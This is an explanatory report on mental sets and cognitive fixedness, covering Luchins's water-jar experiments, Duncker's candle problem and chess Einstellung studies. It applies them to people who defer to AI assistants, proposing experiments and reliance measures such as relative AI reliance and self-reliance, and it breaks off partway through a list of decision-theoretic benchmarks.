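# Mental sets and cognitive fixedness in people who defer to AI: how they could arise and how to measure them

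## What a mental set is, and what deferring to a machine adds to it

A mental set is a tendency to approach a problem in a familiar way, even when another way is better. Psychologists also call it the Einstellung effect, after a German word for attitude, and have studied it with arithmetic puzzles, mazes, anagrams and chess positions. It is one form of cognitive fixedness, the broader failure to see or try alternatives. Other forms are functional fixedness, in which people think of an object only in its usual use, and design fixation, in which people designing something new stay close to an example they have just seen.

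These ideas are older than current artificial intelligence (AI), but they have become relevant to it. Many people now ask an AI system a question before trying to answer it themselves, and some give its answer as their own decision, which this report calls deference. They often do so under uncontrolled use, meaning that they can consult AI freely, with no rule on when to do so, without first giving their own answer, without knowing the error rate, and without any check on outcomes. The worry is that they will come to consult AI by habit, stop looking for other solutions, and assume that a machine's judgement is better than a person's. Whether this has happened to a particular group of loan officers or planners is an empirical question, and the oldest tools for answering it come from an experiment with water jars.

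### Luchins's water jars

Abraham Luchins published the experiment in 1942. *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) traces it to unpublished work that Zener and Duncker did in Berlin between 1925 and 1930. The solver gets three unmarked jars of known size and unlimited water, and has to measure out a given amount. Suppose jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the goal is 100. The solver fills B, then pours from it into A once and into C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. The same recipe, B − A − 2C, solves five problems in a row.

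Then the problems change without warning. With jars of 23, 49 and 3, the recipe gives the required 20 (49 − 23 − 6), but so does 23 − 3. A problem like this, which both the practised method and a simpler one solve, is called a critical problem. The next problem has jars of 28, 76 and 3 and requires 25. The recipe gives 42, while A − C gives 25. This is an extinction problem, which a simpler method can solve but the practised one cannot. Luchins included it to break the habit. Two more critical problems follow, to test whether the habit returns. Sovansky and Ohlsson (2016) print the whole series in *When High WMC Promotes Mental Set*.

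| Problem | A | B | C | Goal | Does B − A − 2C work? | One-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice 1 | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | yes | none |
| Practice 2 | 14 | 163 | 25 | 99 | yes | none |
| Practice 3 | 18 | 43 | 10 | 5 | yes | none |
| Practice 4 | 9 | 42 | 6 | 21 | yes | none |
| Practice 5 | 20 | 59 | 4 | 31 | yes | none |
| Critical 1 | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | yes | A − C |
| Critical 2 | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | yes | A + C |
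| Extinction | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | no | A − C |
| Critical 3 | 18 | 48 | 4 | 22 | yes | A + C |
| Critical 4 | 14 | 36 | 8 | 6 | yes | A − C |

Luchins and Luchins (1996), in *Einstellungs-Effekte*, report results for 79 Brooklyn College students from the original study. The students used the long recipe in 82% of their answers to the first two critical problems. On the extinction problem, 56% of them failed, although it took only one subtraction and they had two and a half minutes. They used the long recipe in 64% of their answers to the last two critical problems.

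Those numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison to people who never practised the recipe. Ellis and Reingold (2014) note in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* that people new to the task solve the extinction problem quickly, so the problem is not hard in itself. Crooks and McNeil (2009) provide figures for this comparison in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*. They randomly assigned 81 undergraduates to solve 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems, then gave everyone Luchins's critical and extinction problems.

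| Number of practice problems | None | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the shortcut on both early critical problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the extinction problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the shortcut on both later critical problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

A single practice problem was enough to make most students miss the shortcut. Luchins had remarked that practice beyond the first problem made no difference, but he seems to have been wrong, because flexibility kept falling with more practice. The groups were small (21 students without practice, and about a dozen on average in each of the others), so the overall trend is more reliable than any single group's result. About a quarter of the unpractised students also missed the shortcut at least once, so a long-winded answer doesn't prove a set unless we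 know how often people give it without practice. Of the 81 students, 79 got both early critical problems right, so at that stage the set mostly made solutions less elegant and perhaps a few seconds slower. It led to wrong answers only when the practised method stopped working, and then mainly in the groups with the most practice.

The strength of the effect depends a good deal on who takes the test. Luchins and Luchins gave the problems to students at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, a technical university, and selected the 54 who had used the recipe on the last two practice problems, as the Brooklyn students had. These students used it in 56% of answers on the early critical problems, and only 14% failed the extinction problem. Luchins and Luchins suggest several reasons, including the larger share of mathematics and engineering students, the decline of drill in schools, and the fame of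 the puzzle. Yet among the Chicago undergraduates whom Sovansky and Ohlsson tested, roughly a third of those with low working memory (the capacity to hold things in mind while thinking) failed the extinction problem, as did about two fifths of those with high working memory. After the same five practice problems, student groups have failed it at rates from 0% to 56%. Because there is no standard rate for judging whether a group of decision makers is rigid, they need their own comparison group.

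A mental set is also not a sign of a weak mind. Sovansky and Ohlsson found that, among their 67 students, those with more working memory used the shortcut somewhat less often (a correlation of −0.28). Their explanation is that people have to be able to hold a four-step method in mind before they can get stuck on it.

Shulman raised an objection to the whole procedure that still has force. Someone who knows the recipe can apply it to a critical problem in a few seconds and would probably need longer to find the short way, so sticking with the recipe may be a way to save time rather than a sign of blindness. Shulman wanted tasks in which the detour is clearly worse, and tried one on ten rats. They learned a short path to food and ran it ten times, then a harness forced them along a zigzag path about fifty times. With the harness off, the rats took the zigzag far more than in their first runs,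 though the short path was open. That is suggestive, but rats in a maze are very different from people solving problems on paper. For people, the extinction problem provides a better reply, because the recipe yields 42 when the goal is 25, so using it saves no time. Persistence on a critical problem is therefore compatible with sensibly saving effort, but that explanation is much less plausible when people fail an extinction problem that their untrained peers solve.

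Luchins took the darker view. He described the point at which "instead of the individual mastering the habit, the habit masters the individual". Psychology Software Tools, which makes software for experiments, reprints the line with its version of the task.

### Candles and chess

Karl Duncker, one of the two Berlin experimenters, published a puzzle in 1935 that demonstrates functional fixedness. He gave people a candle, matches and a box of tacks and asked them to attach the candle to a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. *Expectation Violation in Political Decision Making* gives Duncker's explanation that people fixated on the objects' usual functions, so they saw a box full of tacks as a container and not as a ledge. The puzzle is much easier when the box is empty at the start.

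People attempt the candle problem without a run of practice problems first. The obstacle comes from what they already know about boxes, and it is unclear how much this has to do with habit in the ordinary sense. *Can Habits Impede Creativity by Inducing Fixation?* reports an experiment in which people were scored on a task that measures slips into habitual action, then given the candle problem and two spatial puzzles. People less prone to habit did better on a pyramid puzzle, but the score did not reliably predict success on a cube puzzle or the candle problem. One result out of three is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to call every failure to see an alternative a habit, or to expect one test to detect all such failures.

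Mental sets affect chess experts as well as novices solving puzzles with jars and candles. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet describe showing expert players a position with two ways to win and asking for the shortest. One was a "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that every good player knows, and the other was a less familiar three-move win. Every player quickly saw the smothered mate and then said he was looking for something shorter. Half of the International Masters found the three-move win, compared with 18% of the Masters (one grade down) and none of the Candidate Masters (the grade below that). The researchers then moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and everyone who had failed now found the three-move win.

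Because chess players have numerical ratings, the researchers could measure the size of the effect. They gave weaker players the altered position, which lacked the familiar solution, and looked for the level at which these players did about as well as the experts had done with the familiar solution present. Players at that level were about three standard deviations weaker than the experts, a gap at which the stronger player almost never loses an ordinary game.

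Bilalić and colleagues recorded the eye movements of new groups of Candidate Masters. Those with both solutions on the board said they were searching for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate and spent little time on the squares they needed. None of them found the shorter win, whereas everyone in a comparable group that saw only the altered position did. *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), the original report of the experiment, concludes that the first idea influences which information a person attends to. The person then sees mostly evidence that fits the idea and takes it as confirmation. The distraction persisted even when the smothered mate was no longer possible. Players who had first worked on the two-solution position took 78 seconds to solve the altered one, against 37 seconds for equally strong players who came to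 it fresh.

Researchers have since used eye-tracking on the water-jar task too. *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure* tested sixty students at Nagoya University on a version with five jars. With jars of 65, 63, 79, 24 and 41 and a goal of 14, for example, the trained route was 79 − 24 − 41 and the better one was 79 − 65. The experimenters compared students who discovered the better route with those who never did. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, which summarizes recent eye-tracking work on the task, reports that people who do not switch keep their attention on the parts of the standard solution, so the effect evidently does not require chess expertise.

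The chess players were sincere but mistaken, and a manager who reports that she weighed other options may be too. Her report is evidence of what she meant to do, but researchers need a record of where she looked or which options she produced to determine what she did.

The effect has a limit that will matter for machines. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013), a separate chess study, included positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided the move, and they gradually looked away from it. People stick with a familiar idea most when it is good enough, and they abandon it when it is plainly bad and they have the skill to see that.

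### Why a set is usually worth having

Most problems resemble earlier ones, and a method that worked before will mostly work again. Bilalić and colleagues describe the set effect as the downside of a normally efficient mechanism, because without knowledge from past experience people would have to meet every situation as if for the first time. It also makes sense to stop at an adequate solution when finding the best one would take more effort than the improvement is likely to be worth. Crooks and McNeil's water-jar figures show the benefit of a set as well as its drawback. Students given one practice problem took 32 seconds to solve it, while students given forty took 18 seconds to solve their last.

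A mental set can even help and hinder someone within the same few seconds. Ellis and Reingold asked sixty students to build five-letter words from three central letters and two of three loose ones. Solutions took 15.3 seconds on average when the central letters formed a word, and 13.4 seconds when the same letters were scrambled. The students spent less time looking at the central letters when they formed a word, presumably because a word is easier to hold in memory, but they were slower overall because they took longer to fit the loose letters into it.

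So a fixed habit is not by itself a fault. *Reconstructing the Einstellung effect* (Binz and Schulz, 2021) defines the effect as applying a repeated solution to a new problem "even though a more appropriate response is available". That last condition is essential, so anyone who claims that a group shows a harmful set has to identify the better response and show that the group could have reached it.

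### Words for relying on machines

No machine offered an answer in any of these experiments, although some students in the 1996 water-jar study worked at a computer terminal. They used the long recipe in about half of their answers to the early critical problems (53% in one group, 49% in another), compared with 42% for students who worked on paper without hurry. Some said that typing encouraged them to work mechanically, and one said that the computer had practically hypnotised him. This is weak evidence that the computer had an effect, because the unhurried paper group had only 18 students, and another 18, who worked on paper with a third less time, used the recipe more than either terminal group did.

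Research on people who take advice from machines has its own vocabulary, and four of its terms come up constantly.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to make errors by following an automated system's wrong output or by missing a problem it failed to flag. For example, a pharmacist might dispense a wrong dose because the software proposed it, or overlook a dangerous drug combination because no alert appeared.

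*Cognitive offloading* is a neutral term for saving mental work by using something outside the head, such as a shopping list, a calculator or a chatbot.

*Algorithm appreciation* is the tendency to give the same advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a person.

*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to prefer human judgement even when the algorithm has the better record. It often appears after people have seen the algorithm make a mistake.

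A person has a mental set when practice at something shapes how they approach the next problem. Automation bias, algorithm appreciation, algorithm aversion and cognitive offloading are not mental sets, because each can occur without this effect of practice. Automation bias can occur on a person's first day with a new system, and appreciation and aversion can show up in a single choice between two advisers. A person can offload work for years and still be ready to work unaided when there is reason to. Any of the four might help a set to form, but finding one of them in a study does not show that a set has formed.

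### Three things that the claim about AI runs together

People who say that AI is making decision makers rigid usually mean more than one thing. This report distinguishes a mental set for using a method the machine supplied, a mental set for consulting the machine and accepting its answers, and a belief that the machine is superior. This is a working division, made so that each part can be tested separately, and is not a standard scheme in psychology.

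A person could form a mental set for a method that an AI supplied. For example, a stock planner asks an AI assistant how to set monthly orders, and it suggests averaging the past twelve months and adding a tenth. This works well until the only customer for one product writes to say exactly how many units he will take next month. The planner still uses the same rule, even though the planner may not have opened the assistant for months. This is the water-jar effect with a method learned from an AI. Luchins's evidence bears on it quite directly, but doesn't show whether a method from a machine is harder to abandon than one from a colleague or a textbook.

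**A set for consulting and accepting the machine.** Here the practised method is to ask and then adopt the answer. The answers themselves may differ every time, so the person's work can look varied while the way of arriving at it never changes. The planner with this set asks the assistant for next month's figure while the customer's letter lies on his desk. Both of Luchins's problem types carry over. A critical problem becomes a question that the machine gets right but that the person could have settled at a glance. An extinction problem becomes one that the machine gets wrong and the person could get right from what he already has. (Test-makers have several such tasks to choose from.)

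Errors can be harder to notice with an assistant than in the jar problems. A jar solver can see that a method has failed when the sum comes to 42 and the target is 25. A wrong answer from an assistant may read exactly like a right one, and in uncontrolled use nobody checks the outcome later. Sheridan and Reingold's chess players dropped the familiar move when they could see that it was a blunder, but a person who accepts a plausible error gets no such signal. This suggests that a set for consulting an assistant would be harder to break than a set for a recipe, although the jar and chess studies did not test this.

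**A belief in machine superiority** is a general assumption, held before looking at the case, that a machine's judgement is better than a person's. Unlike a set, it is an opinion. It can be true of some kinds of task and false of others, and good evidence may change it. Unlike the chess players, who could not report their set at all, people can usually report this belief, so researchers measure it with questionnaire scales.

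A person can have any one of these without the others. A bookkeeper has only the method if she learned a routine from a chatbot and still forces every account into it, though she has cancelled her subscription and thinks little of chatbots. A claims handler has the habit of consulting without the belief if he says the office system is mediocre but still opens it first on every file, because that is how he starts a file, and passes on what it proposes. A radiologist has the belief without either set if she is convinced that software reads scans better than any colleague but writes down her own reading and goes through the alternatives before she looks at the software's.

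The distinction determines what a piece of evidence can support. A questionnaire would identify the radiologist but not the claims handler. A puzzle test with the AI switched off might identify the bookkeeper, but the claims handler could easily pass it because he would have no machine to consult. A high rate of agreement between staff and system, often the only figure an organisation has, is consistent with all three conditions. It is also consistent with staff who have none of them and use a system that is nearly always right.

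## How AI use could make thinking more rigid

Luchins's students acquired their mental set through practice, and the chess players got theirs from a winning pattern they already knew. People who use an AI assistant might become fixed in either way. They might also stop checking their own ideas, or pick up a familiar method that the assistant keeps proposing. These explanations lead to different predictions, so researchers need to test them separately.

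Research on people who hand thinking tasks to AI is scattered. Agrawal, Sutar and Singh (2026) reviewed 36 studies in *Cognitive Task Substitution, Cognitive Offloading, and Behavioral Dependency on Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Technologies*. The participants ranged from young children to senior executives, and eight of the papers were conceptual. The reviewers did not assess the quality of the studies, so their review is more useful for seeing what has been studied than for judging which findings are true.

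### Asking the machine keeps working

Crooks and McNeil's students became less flexible the more times in a row the long recipe worked. A mental set for consulting an AI assistant could form the same way. Asking is quick and usually succeeds, and each success makes the person more likely to ask again.

Uncontrolled use distorts this learning, because people notice few of the failures. Suppose that an assistant answers 85 of 100 questions correctly and that staff notice one in five of its errors. They notice 3 failures, so the assistant seems to have succeeded 97 times. If they noticed the same share of errors from an assistant that got only 60 right, it would seem to have succeeded 92 times. The habit could therefore grow almost as fast with a poor assistant as with a good one. Free access also encourages the habit, because asking takes very little effort.

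Researchers could test this account by randomly assigning people 1, 10 or 40 questions that the assistant answers correctly, followed by critical and extinction problems. If the account is right, people with longer runs of correct answers should consult the assistant more often when they don't need to and accept more of its errors. The account would be less plausible if 40 correct answers had no more effect than one, or if people stopped relying on the assistant as soon as they had better information. Increased trust alone would not confirm the account, because a long run of correct answers is also a good reason to trust an adviser.

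Some evidence suggests that people don't ask AI for advice automatically. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants requested it substantially less often when money depended on their answers. But the experiment was short, and months of daily use might create a stronger habit.

Counting how often people ask AI for help may also miss what they learn. In a theoretical paper, *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, Ru (2026) proposes that good and bad outcomes change the likelihood of whole sequences of steps. After a serious error, for example, a person might consult AI as often as before but defer to it less, checking its sources and comparing its answer with her own. Researchers therefore need to record what people do before and after they ask.

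### The answer arrives before the person has thought

An AI answer could direct a person's attention, as the first idea did for the chess players. A loan officer who reads an AI's "low risk" rating before opening a file might notice the applicant's steady salary more than the recent missed payments. This fixation would be limited to that case, and would become a lasting mental set only if the officer came to approach every case that way.

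Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same cases and the same AI answers, but having one group write down a judgement before seeing the answer. If the account is right, people who see the answer first should think of fewer alternatives and spend less time on evidence against it. Finding that the order made no difference would count against the account. So would finding that people who saw the answer first studied the contrary evidence just as closely and still accepted the answer. That would suggest that they accepted it because they trusted the AI's judgement more than their own, not because its answer had misdirected their attention.

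In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, participants could suspend judgement instead of answering. AI advice sharply reduced how often they did so, even when the advice was wrong and whether or not money was at stake. When money was at stake, people were somewhat more willing to suspend judgement, but their accuracy improved only if they had advice. Seeing an answer thus seems to make people settle questions they would otherwise leave open. But someone's choice to answer doesn't show where they looked, so misplaced trust could explain this result as well as misdirected attention.

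Many products now show the AI's answer first by default. The same paper mentions search engines that show AI summaries, writing assistants that make unrequested suggestions, and workplace software that may display a recommendation before the user has formed a view. Under uncontrolled use, no rule requires people to commit to their own answer beforehand, so the software's design determines whether the AI's answer or their own comes first.

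### People stop monitoring their own thinking

Metacognition is awareness and control of one's own thinking, including planning how to tackle a problem, checking progress and reviewing the result. People can offload work without giving this up, as when a lawyer has an assistant draft a contract and then examines every clause. But Xiao, Men and Zhang (2026), in *Metacognitive disengagement and knowledge innovation quality in human–AI collaboration*, argue that offloading tends to weaken metacognition. People have less to check when they have not worked through the steps themselves, and they see less need to check if they consider the AI reliable.

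The researchers call this metacognitive disengagement and ran four experiments on it with participants recruited online. In the first two, a chat assistant gave the high-delegation group substantial suggestions and the low-delegation group only brief factual answers. In the last two, the researchers also encouraged the high-delegation group to use the assistant fully and minimise effortful thinking, and asked the low-delegation group to work out the core of the proposal themselves. Afterwards, participants rated nine statements, such as "I rarely spent time planning the steps to solve the problem", from 1 to 7, with higher scores indicating more disengagement.

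| Experiment | People | Task: write a proposal for | Score with more AI help | Score with less AI help | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | a smart-home product | 4.82 | 3.96 | d = 0.67 |
| 2 | 162 | a service for elderly people and children | 4.91 | 4.03 | d = 0.71 |
| 3 | 176 | the renewal of a public space | 5.02 | 3.87 | d = 0.95 |
| 4 | 240 | an employee benefits plan | 5.08 | 3.92 | η² = 0.144 |

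Cohen's d is the difference between groups in standard deviations, and by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The η² figure means the level of delegation accounted for about 14% of the variation in scores.

In the third experiment, three experts rated the high-delegation group's proposals lower in quality (3.95 against 4.78 out of 7, d = 0.75) without knowing which group had written them. The fourth experiment compared a simple version of its task with a complex one. Complexity did not change how much people disengaged, but disengagement was associated with a larger loss of quality on the complex version. The loss was smaller among people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly.

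The pattern is consistent, but the disengagement scores are hard to interpret. People whom researchers encourage to minimise effort may report less planning simply because they followed the instructions. Even in the first two experiments, someone whose assistant had supplied the plan could truthfully agree that they had planned little. The expert ratings are better evidence of harm, but the assistant worked from the researchers' templates and knowledge base, so the weaker proposals may partly reflect its limits. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the high- and low-delegation groups differed in several ways, and that a single session cannot show whether disengagement lasts. In the first experiment, people more familiar with AI reported less disengagement. That correlation was weak, but we would expect the opposite if experience with AI reduced monitoring.

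A better test would plant errors in the assistant's work that participants can catch. If offloading reduces monitoring, people who delegate more should catch fewer errors, and a short prompt to plan or review should help them catch more. If people who report little monitoring catch as many errors as everyone else, the questionnaire probably measured whether they or the assistant did the work, rather than how much they monitored it. Less mental effort is not harmful in itself. Agrawal and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study of 26 adults in which saving information to a device reduced activity in a prefrontal area and improved memory for what came next.

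Uncontrolled use gives people little reason to keep monitoring the assistant, because they don't know how often it is wrong and rarely learn the consequences of leaving an answer unchecked.

### The assistant can have a set of its own

A person may examine every suggestion carefully and still end up with a single method, because the assistant proposes no other. Colleagues who use the same assistant could then all adopt its fixation on that method. Researchers have looked for such fixation in the language models behind chatbots.

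The test closest to Luchins's gives weak evidence of a mental set in language models. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B on twelve sums. Six had a shortcut. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, for instance, the solver can ignore the sevens and add 5 and 9. The other six, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, needed the full calculation. Seeing the longer kind first did not change how many steps the models took on the shortcut sums, and it mostly raised their accuracy. Haq and colleagues still infer a mental set, because the models took three steps instead of one when prompted to reason step by step. But the prompt alone is enough to explain the extra steps, and six sums in each condition are too few to settle the matter.

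Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on medical diagnosis in *MedEinst*, with 5,383 pairs of written cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair consists of a typical "control" case and a nearly identical "trap" case, in which the decisive findings are changed to point to a different disease. The trap rate is the share of pairs in which a model repeats the control diagnosis on the trap case, counting only pairs whose control case it got right.

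| Models | Control cases correct | Both cases correct | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 16% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 11% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 12% | 43% |
| Seven general models with open weights, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 | 40–48% | 11–12% | 43–54% |
| Five models specialised in medicine | 7–45% | 1–12% | 37–66% |
| Two systems that combine several AI agents | 30–32% | 8–10% | 40–42% |

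Newer models have replaced the leading ones in this table, so the figures are not a guide to current assistants. They are also hard to interpret as a measure of fixation, because Chen and colleagues chose cases in which the two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable. Even the best of these models got only 54% of the control cases right, and a model that guessed at random between the two diagnoses would have a trap rate of 50%. The analysis of mistakes is more informative. GPT-5 ignored the decisive symptoms altogether in over 35% of the cases it got wrong. The models had no practice run, so any such preference came from their training, which makes them more like the chess experts than like Luchins's students.

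A similar preference for conventional ideas appeared in a creativity task. In *The paradox of creativity in generative AI* (2025), GPT-4o had to suggest original ways to keep a hen's egg from breaking when it falls ten metres. Most people suggest cushioning the fall, slowing it or protecting the egg. Across 12 runs, about 80% of GPT-4o's ideas belonged to those three categories, compared with 71% of the ideas from 47 people who had done the same task, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o also gave its conventional and unusual ideas almost the same creativity score (5.2 and 5.3 out of 7), whereas people usually rate the unusual ones higher. So it would probably have been little help to a user who asked it to pick out its most original idea.

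None of these three studies tested whether users take on a model's fixation. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to assistants that favour different methods, then changing the problem so that the favoured method fails. If users do take on the fixation, they should use the method their assistant favours and keep using it after it stops working. If their choice of method doesn't differ by assistant, this explanation is wrong. The risk is greatest when a whole office uses one assistant and nobody works out answers without it. A published error rate might not give users much warning, because an assistant can do well on typical cases and badly on unusual ones.

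### AI can also bring in what people would miss

The egg task also supports the opposite view, that AI use could make thinking less rigid. GPT-4o produced about 30 ideas per run, covering six categories, while people typically produced 7 ideas covering four. A typical run contained six unusual ideas, compared with two from a typical person. Someone who could think only of padding the egg might find other ideas in GPT-4o's list, such as changing the egg itself or using a living creature to catch it. This was not a fair comparison of creativity, because people had ten minutes and had to write by hand, but a user who wants more options still benefits from the longer list.

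An assistant could even break a mental set that a person already has. For instance, an assistant that suggested a second candidate move might have helped the chess players who missed the shorter win. Han, Zhang and colleagues, whose survey of employees appears below, similarly argue that AI can take over routine searching and present several solutions, which leaves people more capacity to compare and combine them.

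Ru cites design experiments in which generative AI reduced fixation and others in which it increased it, and suggests that both effects could occur in a single sitting. A planner sketching a bus route might get three new routes from an assistant and drop her own half-formed one. To test this, researchers would need to collect people's notes or sketches before the AI contributes, then see which of those ideas survive. They would also need a comparison group without AI, because people abandon many early ideas anyway. If AI added options and early ideas survived equally well in both groups, there would be no sign that the AI's ideas had displaced people's own.

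If AI widens people's thinking, those who use it should consider more options than those who don't, and find the simpler method on a critical problem more often. Reading only the first suggestion would be evidence against this. The effect probably depends largely on what people ask for, since someone who requests ten alternatives has more reason to compare options than someone who requests the answer. People with free access to AI can do either, so access alone need not make them more rigid.

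### Two surveys with opposite results

Yang, Deng and Jiang (2025), in *The impact mechanism of artificial intelligence dependence on college students' innovation capability*, surveyed 1,032 students in China. Those who relied more on AI for understanding and judgement scored higher on cognitive inertia, a tendency to avoid deep thinking and accept ready-made answers. Students one standard deviation higher on this reliance scored 0.57 standard deviations higher on inertia, with the other variables in the model held constant. For reliance on AI as a practical tool, the difference was only 0.16 standard deviations.

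*Enhancing Employee Innovation Through Dependence on AI* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 405 full-time employees in China and found that those who depended more on AI reported greater cognitive flexibility (a correlation of 0.45).

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys measured different things. Yang and colleagues treat dependence on AI for thinking as letting it replace one's own reasoning. That is close to accepting ready-made answers, so a strong link with inertia is partly a matter of definition. The employees, by contrast, rated statements such as "I depend on artificial intelligence to process or assist in work-related activities", and someone who uses AI all day but checks everything could agree with that. They also rated their own flexibility, on a scale that included "I am good at handling various situations flexibly", and averaged 4.2 out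 of 5, which may reflect confidence more than flexibility.

Neither survey can show that AI changed anyone's thinking. The students answered everything in one questionnaire. Han and colleagues asked about dependence first, flexibility six weeks later and innovation six weeks after that, but they measured each only once, so they could not see whether anyone had become more flexible. Both surveys could have produced much the same results even if AI had no effect on flexibility, because students who dislike mental effort might turn to AI more, and adaptable employees might take up new tools sooner.

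Repeating all the questions at each wave would show whether dependence changes before flexibility does, but it would still rely on self-reports. To decide between the two accounts, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to different ways of using AI and test their flexibility on actual problems before and after.

### Which test each explanation needs

| Explanation | Prediction | Kind of test |
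|---|---|---|
| Successful asking becomes a habit | Longer runs of success lead to more needless requests and more accepted errors | Random assignment to short or long runs of correct answers, then critical and extinction problems |
| An early answer directs attention | People who see the answer first think of fewer alternatives and neglect contrary evidence | The same answers before or after people commit to their own, with a record of what they examine |
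| Offloading reduces monitoring | People who delegate more catch fewer errors, and a prompt to review helps | Planted errors, with and without the prompt, over several weeks |
| The assistant passes on its own set | People keep the method that their assistant favours after it stops working | Random assignment to assistants that favour different methods, then a changed problem |
| AI widens the search | People consider more options and still develop their own ideas | A record of ideas before AI use, and a comparison group without AI |

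## Separating fixed acceptance from sensible reliance

Several of these tests count the errors that people accept from an assistant, but anyone who follows a good adviser will accept some errors. Suppose an assistant gets 90% of one kind of question right, a person working alone gets 70% right, and nothing about an answer shows whether it is wrong. She will get the most questions right by accepting every answer, including the wrong ones. This situation is no longer unusual. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

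A high acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence of fixedness. A person's acceptance is fixed if she keeps accepting answers despite signs of error that she could have noticed and used. The sign might be a fact in the case, like the letter on the stock planner's desk, a sum that doesn't add up, or a record of earlier mistakes. A person who accepts wrong answers that look exactly like right ones is only unlucky.

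### Counting the disagreements

When a person and a machine give the same answer, nobody can tell which of them the person relied on. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people write down an answer, look at the machine's advice and then give a final answer. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas for their two measures, which in words are:

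- Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

As an invented example, suppose a team of claims handlers judges 200 insurance claims as valid or invalid.

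| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 130 | 130 |
| wrong | right | 40 | 34 |
| right | wrong | 20 | 5 |
| wrong | wrong | 10 | 0 |
| All cases | | 200 | 169 |

Relative AI reliance is 34 ÷ 40 = 0.85, and relative self-reliance is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25. The handlers usually accepted correct advice, but they also usually gave up a right answer when the AI contradicted it. Their final answers matched the AI's in 189 of 200 cases, or 94.5%. A second team could have the same agreement rate if it accepted correct advice in all 40 cases and kept its right answer in 11 of the 20 cases where the AI contradicted it. That team would be right 181 times instead of 169, so agreement rate alone can't distinguish the two teams.

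A quick check for fixed acceptance is to compare how often people accept right and wrong advice when it contradicts them. The handlers accepted right advice 85% of the time and wrong advice 75% of the time. If they had ignored signs of error, we would expect the two rates to be about equal. But with so few cases, a ten-point gap could easily be chance. The plausible range for a self-reliance of 0.25 measured on 20 cases runs from about 0.11 to 0.47. Useful cases also become rarer as the AI gets better. If an assistant is right 95% of the time and people can solve half of the questions it gets wrong, 1,000 decisions yield only 25 chances to see whether they keep their own right answer, which is why many experimenters plant errors.

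Researchers have not settled on these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, all of which tried to measure appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance, while 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and eight simple agreement with the AI. The choice of measure affects the result. An older method counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had given that answer before seeing the advice. For the claims handlers, this would raise the number of over-reliant decisions from 15 to 25, although the AI did not change the person's answer in the extra ten. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, and few followed people's reliance over time, so they provide little evidence about habits at work.

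A single combined score can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations of the AI's advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain must have come from cases where the advice was right, so it isn't evidence that explanations helped people spot errors.

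The two-step procedure has a drawback for studying uncontrolled use, in which people often see the AI's answer before forming their own. Making them write down an answer first may change the behaviour the researcher wants to observe. The researcher can instead use the answers of a similar group without AI to estimate what people would have answered, but this works for averages and not for individuals.

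### What the best use of the advice would have achieved

Appropriate reliance usually means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, but this definition can lead to contradictory conclusions. The claims handlers were right in 84.5% of cases and the AI in 85%, so they would have done slightly better by always following it, which looks like under-reliance. But they accepted 15 wrong pieces of advice and rejected only six right ones, which looks like over-reliance.

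Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, resolve this by separating how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. For the handlers it is 49 out of 60, or 82%. Guo and colleagues then compare actual performance (B) with three scores for an ideal decision-maker, who has the same information and can choose only between the person's first answer and the AI's:

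- The baseline, R₀, is the score from always following whichever of the two is better on average. Here it is the AI's 85%.
- The benchmark, R, is the score from making the best choice in each case. If the available signs always revealed who was right, it would be (130 + 40 + 20) ÷ 200 = 95%.
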